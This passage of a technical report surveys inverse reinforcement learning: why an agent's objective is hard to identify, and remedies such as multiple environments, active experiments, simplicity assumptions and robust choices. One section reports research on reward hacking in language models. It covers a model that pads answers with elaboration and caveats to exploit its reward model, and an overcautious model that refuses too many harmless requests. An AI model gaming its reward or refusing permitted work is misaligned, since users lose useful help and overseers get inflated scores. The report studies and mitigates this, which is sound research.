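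The recovered rewards passed the test that the robots' rewards had failed. The retrained models scored an average of 4.41 on the true reward, up from 2.15 before training. The models they were meant to match averaged 4.55, so retraining reproduced 94% of their improvement.

The test was probably easier than the one for the robots, because the reference-model penalty discourages the new model from giving answers very different from those the observer has seen. Matching the behaviour also doesn't require an accurate reward. Beigi and colleagues trained another set of models to prefer the trained model's answers to the original's, without building a separate reward. These models matched the trained model's behaviour slightly better, with a score of 4.52 and a win rate of 49.6%.

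The correlation for one reward model rose from 0.79 with 5,000 sets of answers to 0.89 with 50,000, but stayed at 0.89 with 100,000. Doubling the size of the network that learned the reward made no difference either. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the correlation is limited by how much the differences between the models' answers can reveal about the reward.

### A total or its terms?

These comparisons test only the total reward. To look for separate terms, Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into learned features and tested whether some of them reflected *reward hacking*, or earning a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model. They collected known examples of reward-hacking answers and identified the features that contributed unusually strongly to those answers' rewards.

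In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the researchers flagged 22 features. They used GPT-4o to describe the text that activated each one, then grouped the descriptions into four families: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. In a model that refused too many requests, they found 19 features in three families, including standard refusal phrases and appeals to safety.

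The flagged features seem to capture something real. When a hacked answer was compared with an ordinary one from the model that gave overlong answers, the features' combined contribution was higher for the hacked answer 88% of the time. Comparing length alone would identify the hacked answer 79% of the time. When the researchers retrained the overcautious model with a penalty on its flagged features, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23% to 8%. It still refused 91% of harmful requests, slightly more than before.

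However, a reward model with a single bias towards long answers could produce all 22 length features, since elaboration, repetition, caveats and padding all make an answer longer. The feature counts therefore don't show that the original reward had 22 terms for length or 19 for caution. The method also needs examples of the bad behaviour, typically 100 to 500, so it is better suited to explaining a known problem than to finding an unknown goal.

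The reward model ArmoRM-8B combines several objectives, so the researchers could have checked whether the recovered features corresponded to them, but they report only how well the recovered total reward matched the model's. This match was the least accurate of the five reward models tested. That would be expected if rewards with more components were harder to recover, but one case is weak evidence because the reward models differed in many other ways.

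Beigi and colleagues did not vary the number of terms while keeping everything else the same. To measure the effect of that number, researchers could train copies of one language model on rewards with one, two and five known terms, then ask an observer who sees only the answers to recover each term's weight.

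## Ways to reduce the ambiguity

When several objectives fit an agent's behaviour equally well, watching more of the same behaviour won't separate them. The observer can instead watch the agent under different conditions, assume that its objective has few components, or choose an action that works tolerably well under every objective that fits.

### Watching a second driver

Take the driver who stops for coffee, and suppose she is noisily rational with a known β. Let x be her reward for turning towards the café minus her reward for turning towards the office, and let y be her reward for driving from the café to the office. With γ = 0.9, her choices at home reveal only that

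x + 0.9y = 9

The true values are x = 0 and y = 10, but the shaped values x = 4.5 and y = 5 fit as well. Now suppose her brother makes the same commute for the same rewards but is less patient, with γ = 0.5. His choices reveal that

x + 0.5y = 5

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4y = 4, so y = 10 and x = 0. Under the shaped values, the right-hand side of the brother's equation would have been 7.

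Changing the roads can also reduce the ambiguity. If roadworks divert the café road straight to the office, the driver can't get a coffee either way, so her choice depends only on x. She splits her mornings evenly, which shows that x = 0, and y = 10 follows from her earlier behaviour. The observer still can't learn how she feels about leaving home, because she leaves home whichever turn she takes.

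*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that, for agents with the randomness bonus, behaviour under one set of conditions leaves one number per state in the reward undetermined. But behaviour under two known discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. This is because shaping terms depend on the discount factor and the transition probabilities, so a change to the reward that doesn't affect behaviour in one setting usually does in another.

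Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a rank test. Since both agents have the same reward, the formula for recovering it must give the same answer for each:

β ln π₁ + (E − γ₁P₁)v₁ = β ln π₂ + (E − γ₂P₂)v₂

The unknowns are the 2n values in v₁ and v₂. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when

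rank[E − γ₁P₁, E − γ₂P₂] = 2n − 1

In the town with 100 states and four actions, this gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns. Observing one driver leaves 100 dimensions of the reward undetermined, while observing two reduces that number to 200 minus the rank of the equations, or one dimension if the test succeeds.

Many pairs of environments pass. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and all passed. A grid of 100 cells also passed, where the agent's moves were random 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other.

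If the two agents differ only in their discount factors, the test reduces to the same condition that lets an observer recover a reward based only on where the agent is. The chessboard therefore fails again, whatever the discount factors are.

### When the environments are too similar

Rolland and colleagues also studied a firm that decides how much to invest. Its state consists of its capital and its current productivity, each with 20 possible values, for a total of 400 states. They compared two versions of the firm that differed only in how much productivity fluctuated. The rank was 552 rather than the 799 needed, so adding the second firm reduced the undetermined dimensions only from 400 to 248.

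Observing both firms didn't identify the reward, for two reasons. The fluctuations don't affect how capital accumulates, so any shaping term based on capital alone is the same for both firms. The firms also can't influence their productivity, so a reward that depends only on productivity never changes what they do. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such an *exogenous* variable, no number of experts is enough to identify an unrestricted reward.

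Restricting the reward to a few features reduced the ambiguity. The firm's true reward was a weighted sum of three features (its sales, the capital left after depreciation, and its investment), with weights 1, 1 and −1. With k features, the test requires a rank of 2n + k, which here is 2 × 400 + 3 = 803. The rank was 803, so the observer could recover all three weights, with no unknown constant.

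This success is more fragile than it looks. Next period's capital is the sum of two of the features, the capital remaining after depreciation and investment. Current capital minus γ times next period's capital is a shaping term, and it combines the same two features. With 10% depreciation and γ = 0.9, it equals 0.21 times the remaining capital minus 0.9 times investment. A firm with weights of 1.21 and −1.9 would therefore invest exactly as one with weights of 1 and −1 does, however much productivity fluctuates. The rank of 803 presumably comes from rounding capital to 20 values, so that next period's capital no longer exactly equals the sum of the two features. Observing a firm with a different discount factor would separate the two weights without relying on the rounding.

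A reward can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward fitted to two experts gives the best policy in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would not rule out any more rewards. This condition held when the experts were the two firms and the third environment was a firm with much larger fluctuations, even without the restriction to three features.

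In another test, wind pushed an agent around a grid, and the environments differed in how often the wind blew from each direction. The reward was never fully identifiable, but with four experts the fitted reward gave the best policy under new winds, and more experts added nothing. Rolland and colleagues suspect that this limit is linked to the number of wind directions. That makes sense if there are four directions, because any wind pattern is then a weighted combination of four suitably different ones.

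The choice of environments the observer sees can matter as much as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same two features but different layouts. Every reward that fits the feedback from the first grid also fits the feedback from the second, so a reward learned in the first grid works in both. A reward learned only in the second grid may fail in the first, because some rewards that fit the second grid's feedback don't fit the first's.

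Imperfect demonstrators can also reduce the ambiguity. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine several demonstrators who each fall short of the optimum by a stated amount. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards that fit, and the paper gives an exact condition for when it shrinks the set. But the observer has to know how far from optimal each demonstrator is.

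### Choosing what to watch

An observer who can design the agent's environments needs surprisingly few of them to reduce the ambiguity. Amin and Singh consider an optimal agent whose reward depends only on its location, and an observer who can freely rearrange the connections between locations.

1. To find the agent's favourite place, the observer pairs the places off and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other place in the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates, so 100 places take seven experiments. Finding its least favourite takes seven more.
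2. In every other place, the observer offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best place or the worst. If the agent accepts the gamble, the observer makes it less attractive next time, and if not, more attractive. Each experiment halves the uncertainty about every place at once, so seven experiments measure each reward to within 1% of the gap between best and worst.

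This makes 21 experiments for 100 places and 35 for 10,000. The count grows slowly because each experiment shows the observer what the agent would do in every place. For 100 places, the seven experiments with gambles provide nearly 700 separate answers, so the number of answers still grows in proportion to the number of rewards.

Few observers have this much control. Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some square by more than 5. Their greedy method considers ten random mazes at a time and picks the one that would rule out the most reward functions in the worst case. After 25 mazes, its largest error was 0.27. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes,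 which the greedy method reached after 16.

This kind of greedy choice is provably within a logarithmic factor of the best possible strategy. But the proof measures success by the volume of the remaining set of rewards, and a set with a tiny volume can still contain very different objectives, as with the ten ranked weights.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes how an observer can choose environments in which to watch a noisy agent whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. The observer first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then watches the agent in the environments where behaviour should depend most on the combinations of weights that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from using the estimated reward in any of the available environments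 shrinks roughly as 1/n.

That rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available, but the bound on the length of the first phase grows in proportion to that number. Extra features also add uncertainty, because the squared radius of the region that contains the true weights grows at least in proportion to the number of weights the environments can identify. In the experiments, choosing environments this way required up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

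### Learning only from mistakes

Often someone other than the learner chooses the tasks. Amin and colleagues introduced *repeated inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an assistant acts for a person in one task after another. If the assistant's choice is worse than the person's own by more than a threshold ε, the person shows it what they would have done. The assistant knows the reward specific to each task and has to learn the part of the person's reward that stays the same across tasks.

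Suppose an assistant plans routes for the driver. It keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) containing all the weights she might have, and plans as if the weights at the centre were correct. Each correction she makes shows that her weights lie on one side of a flat boundary through the centre. The assistant discards the half on the other side, then finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

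For d features, with weights between −1 and 1 and suitably scaled feature values, the number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

For ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Features | Share of the volume each correction removes, at least | Most mistakes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 48 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 1,064 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 4,356 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 121,027 |

With more features, each correction removes a smaller share of the volume and the assistant has more volume to remove, so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the bound. Amin and colleagues also prove that any method makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d ln(1/ε) in the worst case. A better method might avoid the quadratic growth, but its worst-case number of mistakes must still grow at least in proportion to the number of features.

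These bounds limit the number of mistakes the assistant makes, not the number of tasks it sees. If the driver makes the same trip every day, the assistant makes at most one mistake and then copies her, without ever learning why she chooses that route. It learns more when the tasks vary, but only by making mistakes on some of them.

If the assistant can choose the tasks, it can add a known reward for each place and adjust these rewards until the person's choices change. The number of demonstrations needed then depends only on the accuracy required, not on the number of places, again because each demonstration gives information about every place. The known rewards also reveal the scale of the person's own rewards.

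### What no experiment can remove

An observer who can design every environment still can't learn everything about an optimal agent. Without known payments, the observer can't determine the scale of the agent's reward or any constant added to it, and can't rule out that the agent wants nothing. If the observer also allows every possible planner, no experiment can show what the agent wants.

A longer list of components is also more likely to include things the agent can't influence, such as the weather, and components that overlap by definition, such as driving time, waiting time and total time. Changing the roads doesn't reduce the ambiguity caused by either.

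Comparing environments also requires the objective to stay the same. Suppose the driver's brother values a coffee at 8 instead of 10. The observer learns from his choices that x + 0.5y = 4, and combining this with his sister's equation gives y = 12.5 and x = −2.25. The observer concludes that both of them dislike the café road and love coffee. Neither driver's objective includes a dislike of the road, but this conclusion fits both drivers' choices perfectly. A third driver could reveal the mistake, because three equations in two unknowns normally have no solution unless the assumptions are right.

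### Assuming that the objective is simple

An observer who can't collect more varied behaviour can instead make an assumption that narrows down the possible rewards. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, which selects one reward from those consistent with the behaviour. They then prove limits on how much the agent loses in a new environment when the observer estimates this reward from data. They treat the selected reward as the true one, so the limits don't cover the loss from fixing the wrong averages.

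It is less arbitrary to assume that the reward is simple. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab and colleagues study agents whose rewards can change over time. They look for either the reward that changes least often or the one that needs the fewest features.

Their algorithm solves the first problem exactly. It starts from the end of the task and finds the longest final stretch that one fixed reward can explain, then the longest stretch before that, and so on. A reward that explains a stretch also explains every part of it, so making one stretch as long as possible never forces an extra switch of reward elsewhere.

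The choice of reward for a later stretch doesn't matter either. It changes the value of reaching the end of the earlier stretch, but the observer can compensate by adding the same shaping term at every step of that earlier stretch. (The printed proof adjusts only the last step, which would itself be a switch. The result is still correct, because adjusting every step repairs the argument.)

The algorithm was tested on a five-by-five grid with 50 time steps and five switches, and the results are averages over ten random reward functions. The last column shows how well the recovered stretches match the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random guessing.

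| Trajectories observed | Switches found | Agreement with the true stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

With less data, the algorithm finds too few switches. It accepts any reward that fits some policy within the margin of error, and less data widens that margin, so a simpler reward can fit. An observer with 200,000 trajectories would report that the objective changes about once, when it really changes five times.

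Finding the fewest features is harder. If the rewards are arranged in a table with one column for each time step, the number of features needed is the table's rank, and no efficient method is known for minimising rank in general. Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the table's singular values, which is a convex problem. This is similar to replacing a count of non-zero weights with the sum of their absolute values.

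The test used an agent whose interest in a home square and a water square varied over time. The observer learned the reward on an open grid and used it to predict the agent's behaviour in two new grids, one with extra walls and one with squares that were hard to leave. The scores are log-likelihoods, so numbers closer to zero mean better predictions.

| Source of the predictions | Extra walls | Sticky squares |
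|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Original policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Ashwood and colleagues' method | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The reward with few features came close to the true one. In the grid with extra walls, the two rival methods made worse predictions than an observer who assumed the agent would carry on as before.

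The recovered features also looked like the true home and water maps, but only after the researchers used the true maps to align them. Without the true maps, an observer would know that two features were enough but not which two, as with the mice's goal maps.

### When the simplest objective is false

The driver again chooses between the ring road and the two quiet roads, B along the river and C past the bakery. This time she likes the river and the bakery equally and doesn't care about quiet, so her weights are (1, 1, 0). With β = 1, she takes B on 42% of mornings, C on 42% and the ring road on 16%.

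The weights (0, 0, 1) produce exactly the same pattern of choices. They are the only explanation with a single component, so an observer who prefers simplicity concludes that she wants quiet and has no interest in rivers or bread. If the council then opens road D, which offers only quiet, the observer predicts that she will take it on 30% of mornings, but she takes it on 13%.

The same rule would have worked if her objective had only one component. Any two of the three features affect her choices independently, so two different one-component objectives can't produce the same behaviour.

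Two objectives with at most k components each differ in at most 2k weights. So if every group of 2k candidate features has independent effects on behaviour, at most one objective with k or fewer components can fit. For example, a choice among 11 roads gives ten log-odds. An observer who assumes the objective is simple can therefore recover up to five components from any number of candidate features, as long as the roads combine the features in varied enough ways. Without assuming simplicity, the observer can recover the objective only if there are at most ten candidates. If the true objective has six or more components, a false one that is just as simple or simpler may also fit.

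### Acting without knowing

The neighbour from the start of this report may not need to know whether the driver wants to save time or fuel. Suppose the motorway is closed and he must choose another road for her. The table gives her loss compared with the best available road, in minutes or their equivalent.

| Road | If she cares only about time | If she cares only about fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 10 |
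| Economical | 10 | 0 |
| Middling | 4 | 4 |

If he guesses one objective and acts on it, she may lose 10 minutes. With the middling road, she loses 4 minutes whichever objective is right, even though neither objective alone would lead him to choose it. Lazzati and Metelli recommend this robust choice, which has the smallest worst-case loss over the consistent set.

They guarantee that the true loss is never larger than that worst case, as long as the true objective is in the set, no matter how many components the objective has. If the neighbour can't tell whether the driver minds burning petrol or paying for it, and the price is the same everywhere, this ambiguity adds nothing to the worst case.

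A longer list can still raise the worst case. Perhaps the motorway was also the prettiest road and she cared only about scenery. If the fast road is the prettiest of the remaining three, her losses might be 0 on the fast road, 8 on the economical one and 12 on the middling one. The middling road now has a worst case of 12, so the neighbour should pick one of the other two, each of which has a worst case of 10. Adding one objective has more than doubled the smallest worst-case loss. Because the method uses no probabilities, an unlikely objective affects the decision as much as a likely one.

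It also needs a limit on the size of the rewards. If the driver could care about scenery without limit, every road except the prettiest would have an infinitely bad worst case. Lazzati and Metelli assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much more the agent would value one policy than another. It finds the largest and smallest answers that any reward in the set would give and returns the midpoint, so the worst possible error is half the distance between them. With enough data, the true error exceeds the smallest achievable worst-case error by at most a chosen ε, and halving ε takes about four times as much data.

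In one example, Alice drives along a three-lane road and values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. The observer has six pieces of information about her preferences, including a demonstration and several comparisons, and must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The rewards consistent with the information give answers anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward from the consistent set would have a worst-case error of 1.64.

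The robust answer halves the worst case, but the range still includes zero, so Alice might even prefer steering left, and only more information could settle whether she does.

### What the remedies cost

Of these remedies, only new environments add evidence about the agent, and they usually take the most effort. The observer has to build them or wait for them to arise, know how each one works, and trust that the objective stays the same. An objective with more components also requires more data. When someone other than the observer picks the tasks, a bound on mistakes grows roughly as the square of the number of features.

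Assuming that the objective has few components doesn't require observing the agent in a new environment. However, the observer can't test the assumption on the behaviour that suggested it, because a false objective can fit that behaviour perfectly. The assumption also becomes less reliable the more components the true objective has. Having many irrelevant candidate components does less harm, provided that their effects are distinct enough and the observer has plenty of data.

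An observer can make a robust choice without seeing new behaviour or assuming that the objective is simple. But the observer must know how the answer will be used, and must accept a loss that better information might have avoided. The size of that loss helps the observer decide whether an experiment is worthwhile. Learning whether the driver wants to save time or fuel would save her 4 minutes on each trip while the motorway is closed, so she would recover an hour spent on a test after 15 such trips.
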